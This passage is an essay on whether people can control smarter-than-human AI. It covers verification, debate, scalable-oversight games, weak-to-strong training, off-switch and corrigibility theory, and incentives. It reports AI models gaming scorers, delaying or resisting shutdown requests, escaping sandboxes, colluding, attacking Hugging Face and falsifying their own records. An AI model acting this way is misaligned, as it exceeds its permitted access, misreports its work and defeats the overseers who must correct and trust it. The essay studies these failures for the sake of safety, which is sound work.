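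Time may also be short. Digital Watch's event summary, *Steering the future of AI*, reports that LeCun compared AI risk to the risk of flying but thought human-level AI could arrive within five to ten years. Jets took longer than that to go from first flight to first airline service. But developers can keep refining AI after the first human-level system appears, as engineers did with jets, and they can run thousands of tests in a day.

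### Point by point

The control of ships, trains, planes and rockets relies on five things, and a trained AI agent doesn't share all of them.

| What control of machines relies on | Does it hold for a trained AI agent? |
|---|---|
| Known laws | Mostly fails |
| Limits set by the designer | Holds partly |
| Repeatable tests | Holds partly |
| Survivable failures | Has held so far |
| Absence of aims | Fails |

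Shipbuilders can calculate the effect of a rudder, but AI developers have no theory for working out what a system will do from the billions of learned numbers in its network. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that people grow such systems rather than craft them. Developers can forecast fairly well how much a larger model's average error at predicting text will fall, but they can't infer from that forecast what the model will do with access to a bank account.

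Inspecting an AI system gives partial knowledge of how it works. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, found a pattern of activity in one of its models that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened the pattern, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Nobody can yet identify a system's goals as reliably.

A learned part can still make a machine safer without such a theory. In LeCun and Manyika, LeCun says that cars in Europe must now have automatic emergency brakes, which use neural networks to recognise obstacles, and that these have cut frontal collisions by 40 per cent. But without known laws, engineers have to rely almost entirely on tests, and the braking network has one narrow task that they can test on a track.

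In one way AI is easier to test than any aircraft. Developers can copy a system exactly, give thousands of copies the same situation with small changes, and rerun a failure to find its cause. If 3,000 independent tests that resemble real use produce no failures, developers can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. They can also correct every copy at once, but any flaw they miss will also be in every copy, just as Ariane 5's two units had the same faulty software.

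Aircraft engineers also learned a great deal from models, but they knew when a model's behaviour would carry over to the real thing. Air flows around a small wing in nearly the same pattern as around a large one if both have the same Reynolds number,

Re = ρvL / μ

where ρ is the density of the air, v its speed, L the length of the wing and μ the air's viscosity. In 1923 the American government's aviation researchers began testing models one-twentieth of full size in air at 20 times normal pressure. The extra density made up for the smaller length. AI developers have no such rule for deciding when a small model's behaviour, or an agent's behaviour in a simulated office, will carry over to a larger model or a real office.

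Another problem with the simulated office is that the agent, unlike a wing, may notice that it is in a simulation and behave differently there. Volkswagen's diesel software detected the official emissions test, partly from the fact that nobody was turning the steering wheel, and fully reduced pollution only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the difference by fitting cars with instruments and driving them on real roads. So tests can still work if they are enough like ordinary use, but this becomes harder to achieve as a system gets better at telling the two apart. If the agent could tell it was being tested, even 3,000 clean results would be weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

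Designers can set limits around an AI agent much as they lay rails for a train. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, argues in Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’* that engineers should control outcomes "regardless of what's running inside" a system, and that an agent should never have more permissions than the person operating it. He compares a kill switch to a car's emergency brake, which drivers don't use as their main way of stopping. Garman sells the infrastructure that such agents run on, so he has an interest in people believing this, but his advice is sound because limits on access don't depend on understanding the network.

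Such controls depend on having no gaps. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun calls the recent incidents with AI agents "totally preventable" and blames badly designed sandboxes, the enclosures meant to keep the agents in. If he is right, engineers can fix the sandboxes. But an agent, unlike a train on rails, can look for gaps and may find one that its designers overlooked. LeCun also says that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. That suggests better control is possible, but not that the companies now building agents will achieve it.

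AI failures, including those of 2026, have so far been survivable, and people have been able to investigate them. This is evidence about the systems of the time, with the access those systems had. It is much weaker evidence about a system that could plan better than its investigators.

The last point affects all the others. An agent has aims by definition, and LeCun's design would write them in explicitly. He said the agents in the recent incidents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do." That is a good reason not to call them malicious, but it is also what Russell was warning about. An agent with a delivery to make can treat a locked door or a safety test as an obstacle, even if it has no desire to dominate. Its aims can therefore weaken limits and tests that would work well on a ship.

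An agent that wanted to stay under control could also help by reporting flaws in its own design, whereas the Dali had no way to alert its crew to a loose wire. But people would need some way to know that the agent wanted this. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, warns in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* that intelligence can serve very bad goals, whether those of the people using an AI system or of the system itself.

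The history of machines suggests that people may learn to control something before they fully understand it, even if nobody can describe the safe version in advance. AI could therefore become controllable even though nobody has a safe design today. But this history doesn't show that it will, or that engineers will learn to control it before a failure people can't recover from.

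## What can control of a smarter agent rest on, if not on predicting its actions?

No unaided person can predict every action of a smarter agent, but engineers might still control a smarter AI system through checking, correction and incentives. People already use these methods with the surgeons, lawyers and accountants they hire, whose decisions they could neither predict nor make themselves. They check the results where they can, dismiss those who do badly and sue those who cause harm.

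### Checking results

In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2^67 − 1 is not a prime number, by writing it as a product:

147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

Cole reportedly spent his Sundays for three years finding the two factors. Anyone who can do long multiplication can check them in a few minutes, without knowing how he found them. The multiplication would expose a wrong factor even if he were trying to deceive them.

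A simple program can also check a formal proof, even one that people couldn't have produced. But the check covers only the statement proved. Suppose someone orders a sorting program with a proof that its output is always in increasing order. A program that always outputs an empty list meets this requirement. The customer should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. So people can rely on such a check only if they can state exactly what they want.

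Checks can also rely on randomness. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a user accepts an AI model's answer only if it passes checks that each have a limited probability of passing a false claim. A standard example is checking the product of two matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. To check an answer, a person draws a list of 1,000 random zeros and ones, multiplies the list by each of the original matrices in turn, and compares the result with the list multiplied by the answer. This takes about three million multiplications. A wrong answer passes one check with a probability of at most one half, so it passes 20 independent checks with a probability of at most about one in a million. The agent can't tailor its answer to the checks because it has to answer before the person draws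 the random numbers.

Most of what people want from AI is harder to check than this. To show that a plan is harmless, someone has to rule out every harmful effect. Testing may not be enough, because a program might misbehave on a single input, and there may be too many inputs to try them all. Reading the program might reveal the flaw, but not if the code is a million lines long and too complicated for people to follow.

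Long plans also give a reviewer more chances to miss something. If a plan contains ten harmful steps and a reviewer has a 99 per cent chance of catching each one, there is almost a 10 per cent chance that at least one gets through. In other plans, no step is harmful by itself. An agent might give a new account permission to delete records, for a good reason, and 50 steps later use that account to tidy up some files, including the only evidence of a mistake.

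### Help from other AI systems

People might be able to check more with the help of other AI systems. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a less capable judge decides between them. A judge who couldn't find the flaw in an argument alone might still recognise it when the other debater points it out.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with human and AI judges. The judges chose between two statements about little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic airliners, and then chose again after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. By design, about half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. The debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3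 to 57.6 per cent. When a single AI system argued for one of the answers, accuracy didn't improve.

This is evidence that debate helps human judges, but they were still wrong more than 40 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Groups of people using weighted votes did better, with 65.3 per cent accuracy. Less capable AI judges had mixed results. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though the fall may have been due to chance. If people hand the judging over to AI systems because there is too much to read, they can't count on the same benefit.

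Other work suggests that the best method depends on how weak the judge is. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI systems work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. The weakest judges did 6.3 per cent better on average with this method than with debate, but stronger judges did slightly worse. And if both systems agree on a falsehood, the judge has no disagreement to examine. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) supports using debate to decide which answers to reward in training, but notes that AI critics sometimes invent flaws.

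### How large a gap can an overseer bridge?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how an overseer's chances depend on the gap in ability. They had language models play four games, in which a "Guard" tries to catch or contain a "Houdini". They measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The ratings work like the Elo ratings of chess players. From the results, they estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points stronger than the original overseer:

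| Game | What the Houdini tries to do | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Pass for an innocent villager while eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Win the judge over to a wrong answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a flaw in a program that still passes its tests | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is much higher than the others, but it is barely above the 50 per cent a judge would get by guessing. In the other three games, the overseer's chances are close to the roughly 9 per cent chance of a chess player rated 400 points below the opponent. These estimates already assume the best possible chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. The chain works only if every link does, so if it has three links and each holds with a probability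 of 90 per cent, the whole chain holds with a probability of 73 per cent.

More encouragingly, Engels and colleagues also found that in Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better Guards but hardly better Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attacker more than the defender, but mainly because smarter models more often wrote backdoors that worked. Those backdoors were no harder to spot than weaker models' working backdoors. So the overseer's chances depend not only on the capability gap but also on the rules, which people can partly choose.

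The games are simplified, and the models date from early 2025. The Houdinis were only playing an assigned role. In the wargame, another AI system judged whether they had escaped. A real overseer could also limit an agent's permissions, which would make escape harder. But a real agent might have an advantage of much more than 400 points, and the overseer's estimated success rates fall further as the gap grows.

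Even a high success rate might not be enough, since people would have to oversee one generation of AI after another. Engels and colleagues calculate a half-life for control. Suppose a new generation arrives every τ years, and each has a probability p of escaping control for good. The probability that people are still in control falls to one half after

t = τ × log(1/2) / log(1 − p)

With one generation a year, that is about six and a half years if the chance of failure each time is 10 per cent, and 69 years if it is 1 per cent. The formula keeps p constant, although p might fall as people learn or rise as the systems improve.

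### Training on the part that people can check

Developers can also train a system on the work that people are able to judge, and hope that it behaves equally well on the rest. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI tested a version of this idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They had a small, weak model label examples, labelling some of them wrongly, and then trained a much stronger model on those labels. To measure success, they calculated how much of the performance gap the strong model had recovered:

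PGR = (strong model trained by the weak one − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

For example, suppose the weak model answers 60 per cent of questions correctly, and the strong model would answer 90 per cent correctly if it had learned from correct answers. If the strong model scores 75 per cent after learning from the weak model, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5.

A student can outdo its teacher in this way because it has already learned a great deal in earlier training, so the labels only have to indicate which task to do. If the teacher's errors are random, they contain no pattern for the student to learn. But if the teacher marks every confident-sounding answer as correct, "sound confident" fits the labels better than "be correct", and a capable student may learn to sound confident instead.

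The results varied widely between tasks. On standard language tests, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when supervised by a GPT-2-level model, and nearly 80 per cent when the training also encouraged it to trust its own confident answers. On chess puzzles, the strong model recovered almost none of the gap under the weakest supervisors, although training models of intermediate size in between helped. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, it recovered only about 10 per cent. The last result is the most worrying, because developers use such predictions to train chatbots to behave well.

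The strong models also learned some of their teachers' mistakes, although larger ones copied fewer. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may imitate human errors more easily because they will have learned so much about people. Their experiment may also have been too easy because the strong models had already been trained on many human answers to similar questions, whereas nobody has written down the answers that only a superintelligence could find. According to the theoretical study *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the main limits come from the training objective and from the teacher, which must be accurate and estimate its own error rate realistically.

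More recently, AI systems have improved the method. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem with two small models. Two human researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 in seven days. The copies reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but it brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system.

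The copies also tried to cheat. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. Another ran the code itself and read off the result, instead of having the strong model judge the code. The researchers caught and disqualified these attempts. But they could calculate a PGR only because they had the correct answers, which people overseeing a superintelligence often wouldn't have. In its technical report, Anthropic concludes that the main bottleneck is now designing good evaluations, so even if AI does the research, people still have to work out how to check it.

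### Accepting correction

People don't need to check everything in advance if they can stop an agent and change it when something goes wrong. An agent is corrigible if it doesn't resist being stopped or changed. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when an agent would have its own reason to be corrigible. Their agent wants whatever the human wants, but isn't sure what that is. It can carry out its plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and leave the human free to switch it off.

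Suppose the agent thinks its plan is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0.

- If the agent acts at once, it expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it switches itself off, it gets 0.
- If it defers to a human who always judges correctly, it expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human stops the plan whenever it is bad.

So the agent does best to defer, even though it thinks the plan is probably good. It leaves the switch alone because the human's decision is evidence about whether the plan is good, not because it is obeying an order or overcoming a wish to survive. The human only has to judge the plan once the agent proposes it, not predict it beforehand.

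If the human errs with probability e, a good plan goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4, which is also the probability that the agent's plan is bad. More generally, if the plan is good with probability p (at least one half), deferring is worthwhile only if e is less than 1 − p, which means the human has to be less likely to make a mistake than the agent.

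| Agent's confidence that its plan is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Human error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10e | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 − 10e | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10e | 0% |

An agent that is certain of its own judgement therefore gains nothing by deferring to a human, and loses something if the human ever errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. People trying to oversee a superintelligence might be in the toddler's position.

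A defender of the idea can reply that the agent has to be uncertain only about what people want. A superintelligence would know far more than its passenger about engines and roads, but the passenger might still know better whether they want to go to the gym. The reply is good as long as the human is the best source of that information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that if there are other sources, the agent might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide. A system that could infer people's wishes from their messages and purchases would have such a source.

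Developers could make an agent less certain than its evidence justifies, but this would make it less useful. The more options the agent has, the more usefulness it loses. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance between too much certainty, which gives an agent less reason to let an irrational human switch it off, and too little, which makes it keep asking for permission.

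A further problem arises when the agent knows things the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that the agent's best strategy then sometimes involves avoiding shutdown, even when the human is perfectly rational. For instance, an agent may know that an alarming noise comes from a harmless fan. A rational person who doesn't know this would switch the agent off, so the agent does better for that person by not giving them the choice. Surprisingly, letting the two communicate a limited amount can make the agent defer less. A smarter agent would usually have such private information.

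All these results assume that the agent already wants what is good for the human. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that giving an agent that goal is a difficult open problem. If developers had fully solved it, they would have less need of an off switch. The off-switch game is therefore most useful when they have partly solved it, so that the agent means well but may be mistaken about the details.

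### Why an off switch is hard to reward

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) set out a more demanding definition in *Corrigibility*. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists attempts to change it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and makes sure any agents it builds are corrigible too. They then looked for a utility function that would make an agent behave this way towards a shutdown button, but found none that met all their requirements.

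The obvious approach is to reward the agent for its work while nobody presses the button, and for shutting down once somebody does. Suppose the work earns a reward of 10 and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. The agent can block the button or trick the programmers into pressing it, but doing either reduces its reward by 1.

| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Block it | Get it pressed |
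|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 16 | 13 | 9 | 15 |

If the reward for shutting down is too small, the agent blocks the shutdown button. If the reward is too large, the agent makes sure somebody presses the button, and might do something harmful to alarm the programmers into pressing it. The agent leaves the button alone only when the reward for shutting down nearly equals the reward for continuing to operate.

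Matching the two rewards exactly makes the agent indifferent to the button, but an indifferent agent has no reason to give up even a little reward to repair a broken button, because it expects the same reward whether or not the button works. The match also fails if the agent discovers a way to make its work worth 20 instead of 10, because a fixed reward of 10 for shutting down is then too small again.

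Soares and colleagues also doubt that penalties for deception would help. An agent with a reason to mislead its programmers would look for ways that the definition of deception didn't cover. They compare adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They don't think it is enough for an agent to be uncertain about its goal, either. An agent told to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and eager to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

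Later proposals are meant to avoid these difficulties. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes one by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, in which an agent has preferences only between outcomes of the same length. Such an agent would have no reason to give anything up to last longer, even if it were certain of its goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) claims that a small set of utility functions guarantees corrigibility in a version of the off-switch game with private information. These are advances in theory, but a proof about an agent with certain preferences applies to a trained system only if training has produced those preferences.

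*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) proposes a weaker requirement, that an agent not try to prevent shutdown requests in specified circumstances. The agent may encourage a request if its own actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. Limiting the requirement to certain circumstances seems sensible, since a surgical robot shouldn't stop halfway through an operation because someone pressed a button by accident. But the programmers then have to specify the circumstances, and a clever agent might benefit from making its situation look like an exception.

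*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested how current models respond to requests to stop, by inserting these requests into recordings of AI agents at work and asking seven models how they would continue. The models could check a digital signature to see whether a request came from the authorised operator. In 63,000 tests, they failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of cases, depending on the type of work. Four models stayed at or below 1.1 per cent throughout, but one, Qwen 3.8 27B, reached 11.7 per cent on one set of tasks.

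In most failures in the two sets of standard tasks, the model just kept working, which is much less alarming than sabotaging an off switch. Some models confirmed that a request to stop was genuine but still delayed stopping, and said they wanted to finish. Theory predicts similar behavior from an agent with a task, although a model's stated reason may not be the real cause.

When the models had no signature to check, they had to decide whose orders to accept, a problem that the off-switch game leaves out. Qwen's non-compliance rate rose to 47.5 per cent on the same tasks. A system that lets anyone correct it is easy for the wrong person to control. Biyani and colleagues also hid false requests to stop in files that the agents read. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually complied with genuine requests, stopped for 26 of 32 false ones, while Qwen stopped for none.

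### Incentives and institutions

People also control experts who don't share their goals. Economists call the difficulty of doing this the *principal–agent problem*. A principal, such as a patient, relies on an agent, such as a surgeon, who knows more and may want something different. A surgeon who charges for each operation gains by recommending unnecessary ones, and the patient is unconscious during surgery.

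In 2017 an English court jailed the breast surgeon Ian Paterson for carrying out needless operations. His patients couldn't tell that the operations were needless, but other doctors could, and some colleagues had raised concerns years before anyone stopped him. Control of surgeons, when it works, relies on people with comparable abilities, who train and license surgeons, give second opinions and testify in court. Patients can also choose another surgeon, and surgeons who harm patients may lose money, their careers or their freedom.

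Liability deters an agent only under certain conditions. If cheating gains the agent G, and it gets caught with probability q and then loses L, it does better to behave only if

q × L > G

Suppose a chief executive could gain $10 million by falsifying the accounts and would lose $100 million if caught. Honesty pays if the chance of getting caught is above 10 per cent, so the board hires auditors. Such deterrence can fail even between people of similar ability. In 1999 Enron's board allowed the company's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, to run partnerships that did business with it. The partnerships helped hide Enron's debts until it went bankrupt in 2001. Fastow later went to prison, but that didn't recover the shareholders' losses.

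With a superintelligence, all three quantities become less favourable to deterrence. A very capable agent could hide its actions better, so q would fall. If q fell to 1 per cent, the loss would have to exceed $1 billion to deter the same fraud. An AI system has no body to imprison and may not care about money or reputation. Its owners could threaten to switch it off or retrain it, but this works only if it hasn't disabled the switch. If successful cheating would put the agent beyond later punishment, G might exceed any loss people could threaten.

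Overseers of comparable ability are the check on surgeons and executives that a superintelligence would most clearly lack, at least if the overseers had to be human. It is more likely to have rivals, because several companies might build systems of similar strength, and each system could report on the others. But the systems might do better by cooperating against people, especially if they are copies of one model. Engels and colleagues mention a similar risk in debate, where two advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge. People would also have to decide which system to believe when the reports conflicted.

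Controlling an AI is easier in one respect than controlling a chief executive, because developers can at least try to redesign what the AI wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a company and its employee start with different interests, whereas an artificial agent has no inherent conflict with its designers. Conflict arises because designers can't write a reward that produces the right behaviour in every situation, just as a contract can't cover everything that might happen.

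### A mother and her baby

Geoffrey Hinton thinks developers should make AI systems care about people, because trying to keep the systems permanently subservient won't work. He made that argument at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. He wants people to relate to a superintelligence as a child does to its mother, and Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, describes his proposal as giving AI "maternal instincts". According to an opinion piece on illuminem, he called a mother controlled by her baby the only workable model of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

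One clear strength of the comparison is that it shows influence over a much smarter agent without any of the usual tools. A baby can't predict its mother's actions, understand her plans, punish her or switch her off, yet its crying gets her out of bed at night.

But the baby has very little control. It can get food and comfort, but it can't choose where the family lives or correct its mother if she is wrong about what it needs. Its position is close to that of Yampolskiy's passenger under delegated control, whose car decides that going to the gym is best and drives there. Babies also grow up, and most parents want them to become independent, whereas people might remain in the baby's position forever. The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li called Hinton's proposal the wrong way to frame the problem and argued for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. LeCun agreed that AI should have empathy but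 also wanted it to submit to humans. Hinton thinks that submission won't last.

The comparison also doesn't explain how to produce the instinct. Evolution shaped maternal care over millions of years, in animals whose young survived because of it, yet some mothers still neglect or harm their children. Developers have no comparable process, and they would also have to find out whether a system cared about people or only behaved as if it did. Hinton's proposal is best understood as describing what success might look like if people could no longer enforce anything.

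### What people would still have to predict

Checking Cole's factors requires no prediction about Cole, but few tasks are that easy to check. Developers who train a system on work they can judge have to predict that it will be as careful with work they can't. Someone who relies on an off switch has to predict that the agent won't interfere with it, even after it becomes more capable. Using incentives requires predicting what the agent wants and how much risk it will take to get it. Hinton's proposal requires the largest prediction, that the agent will keep caring about people when nothing forces it to.

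All of these are predictions about how the agent tends to behave across many situations. Someone can make them with no idea what the agent will do next. A patient may be sure that a surgeon won't steal a kidney without knowing where the surgeon will cut. Such a prediction also applies widely, since one judgement about a surgeon's honesty covers thousands of decisions.

But mistakes about dispositions don't average out as mistakes about single actions often do. Suppose people are right to be 99 per cent sure an agent is honest. Over 1,000 decisions, there is a 99 per cent chance that it never lies and a 1 per cent chance that it lies whenever it gains by lying. This is different from expecting about ten lies scattered among the decisions. Random checks could expose scattered lies, but they might never expose an agent that lies only when nobody can check.

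## What do the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 show?

Developers can predict a current AI model's average performance well and its success on a single task fairly well. They are much worse at predicting how it will behave in an unfamiliar setting. In July 2026, several hundred AI agents attacked another company's computers during a test, and the agents' developer learned of the attack about a week later.

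### Averages and single tasks

The average error of a language model at predicting text falls smoothly as the model grows. If N is the number of adjustable values in its network, the error is roughly proportional to

N^(−α)

In 2020 researchers at OpenAI estimated α at about 0.076. A model ten times as large should therefore have about 16 per cent less error.

But a model's average score is a poor guide to how it will do on any particular task. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the model DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8 per cent on problems from an American mathematics competition. Nobody can tell from that score whether the model will solve a given problem, even an obviously easy or obviously hard one. The score is also a poor guide to the model's results on other mathematics tests.

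Their own method, called ADeLe, predicts success one task at a time:

1. Written rubrics rate how much a task demands on each of 18 scales, such as logical reasoning or understanding other minds. The ratings run from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more.
2. A language model applies the rubrics, because people couldn't rate thousands of tasks by hand.
3. The AI system attempts a set of 16,108 rated questions. Its success rates at different levels of demand give it an ability score on each scale.
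4. A simple program learns from these results to predict whether the system will succeed at a new task.

Suppose a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail, because the task needs level 4 on the second scale and the system has only level 2. The forecast includes this reason, so people can check whether it matches what goes wrong.

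One scale measures how much work a task involves. A model with a 97 per cent chance of getting each addition right has only a 74 per cent chance of getting ten right, although ten additions require no more mathematical skill than one.

Zhou and colleagues tried the method on 15 language models. It predicted success better than two standard methods, one that used numerical summaries of each question's text and one that used a language model trained to make the forecast. Its advantage was largest on unfamiliar kinds of task.

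This is outcome prediction, but only on questions with known answers. The rubrics describe difficulties that people understand, so someone would have to extend them to forecast success at tasks no human can do.

The ability scores also leave out what a system tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which uses the same ratings, argues for measuring propensities as well as capabilities. Someone may know that an agent can break into a computer without knowing whether it will try.

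### Do models make the same mistakes each time?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They generally gave a model the same task at least 30 times, and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's typical answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. The model's incoherence is the fraction of its total error that comes from variance, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

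Suppose two models each answer 100 yes-or-no questions many times. The first is always wrong on the same ten questions and always right on the others. The second has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong on every question. Both are wrong 10 per cent of the time, but the first has an incoherence of 0 and the second 0.9. People can learn which questions the first model gets wrong, but they can't predict which ones the second will get wrong next time. However, the second is easier to improve. Asking it each question five times and taking the majority answer reduces its error rate to less than 1 per cent, while the first model would still get the same ten questions wrong.

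Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. This was true even among attempts at the same question, where long and short attempts were about equally accurate. Sonnet 4 responded differently nearly every time it was asked about being disconnected.

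The effect of a model's size was less clear. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. That would help overseers, who can deal with random errors far more easily than with an opponent.

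There is reason for caution about this conclusion, because some of the rise in incoherence on hard questions may come from models getting more accurate. On a yes-or-no question, incoherence equals the share of right answers, so when a model improves from always wrong to right half the time, its incoherence rises from 0 to 0.5.

More importantly, incoherence here means how much an agent's behavior varies between attempts. An agent that does its job in 19 runs and carefully plans a theft in the twentieth would count as highly incoherent, even if it wasn't confused in any single run. Taking a majority vote over repeated runs wouldn't prevent the theft, because the agent would already have committed it.

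### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent receives a known flaw in a program and tries to turn it into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It relied on sandboxes to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

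METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate what happened next. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI says in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that agents ran their own code in 41 places on Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private collections of code.

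The agents were trying to pass their test, but many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. Investigators had access to the agents' written reasoning but still describe their motive for attacking Hugging Face differently. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI's report emphasises that they were looking for solutions to copy.

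The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined it anyway. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would get information for the group. This is evidence against relying on AI systems to report on one another. Many of these agents were copies of a single model, and they cooperated even though their overseers had meant to keep them apart.

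The agents were far from superintelligent, and were better than their overseers only at finding software flaws quickly and in large numbers. Within hours they had worked out how to produce answers that would score well, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. Much of what they did next was an attempt to get round that check. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never put the check in place, so the agents could have cheated successfully on the first night.

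OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier:

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages for one another during training; some reached the internet | An internal team noticed both |
| 27 June | Set off a security alert during a test | Staff found the message board but advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Had taken administrator control of an internal service | Took the service offline, blocked the routes they had used and resumed testing on 7 July |
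| 8 July | Found another way to communicate and reached the internet | Nothing yet |
| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Nothing yet |
| 19 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | Investigated an alert, found the link to Hugging Face the next day and stopped the tests |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these messages as signs that the company missed and failed to act on. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know in early July how significant they were.

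On 5 July, OpenAI mostly blocked the methods that agents had already used. That would have been enough only if there were no other methods or if staff could guess the next one, and the agents found a new one the day after testing resumed. After 20 July, OpenAI at first denied the research environment all outbound network access and later removed the shared service entirely. These measures didn't depend on knowing what the agents would try next.

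Observation failed because nobody was looking at the evidence. These models reason in words before they act, and OpenAI found that they were highly explicit about their attempts to deceive the scorer. OpenAI already used automatic reviewers in its products, but not in this test. In preliminary experiments, it later ran one on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

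Overseers may not keep this advantage. The agents also studied how to falsify their own records. METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. It is hard to tell how consistent these two statements are. If agents learn to falsify records on a larger scale, overseers will be like the tank's controller with a broken sensor.

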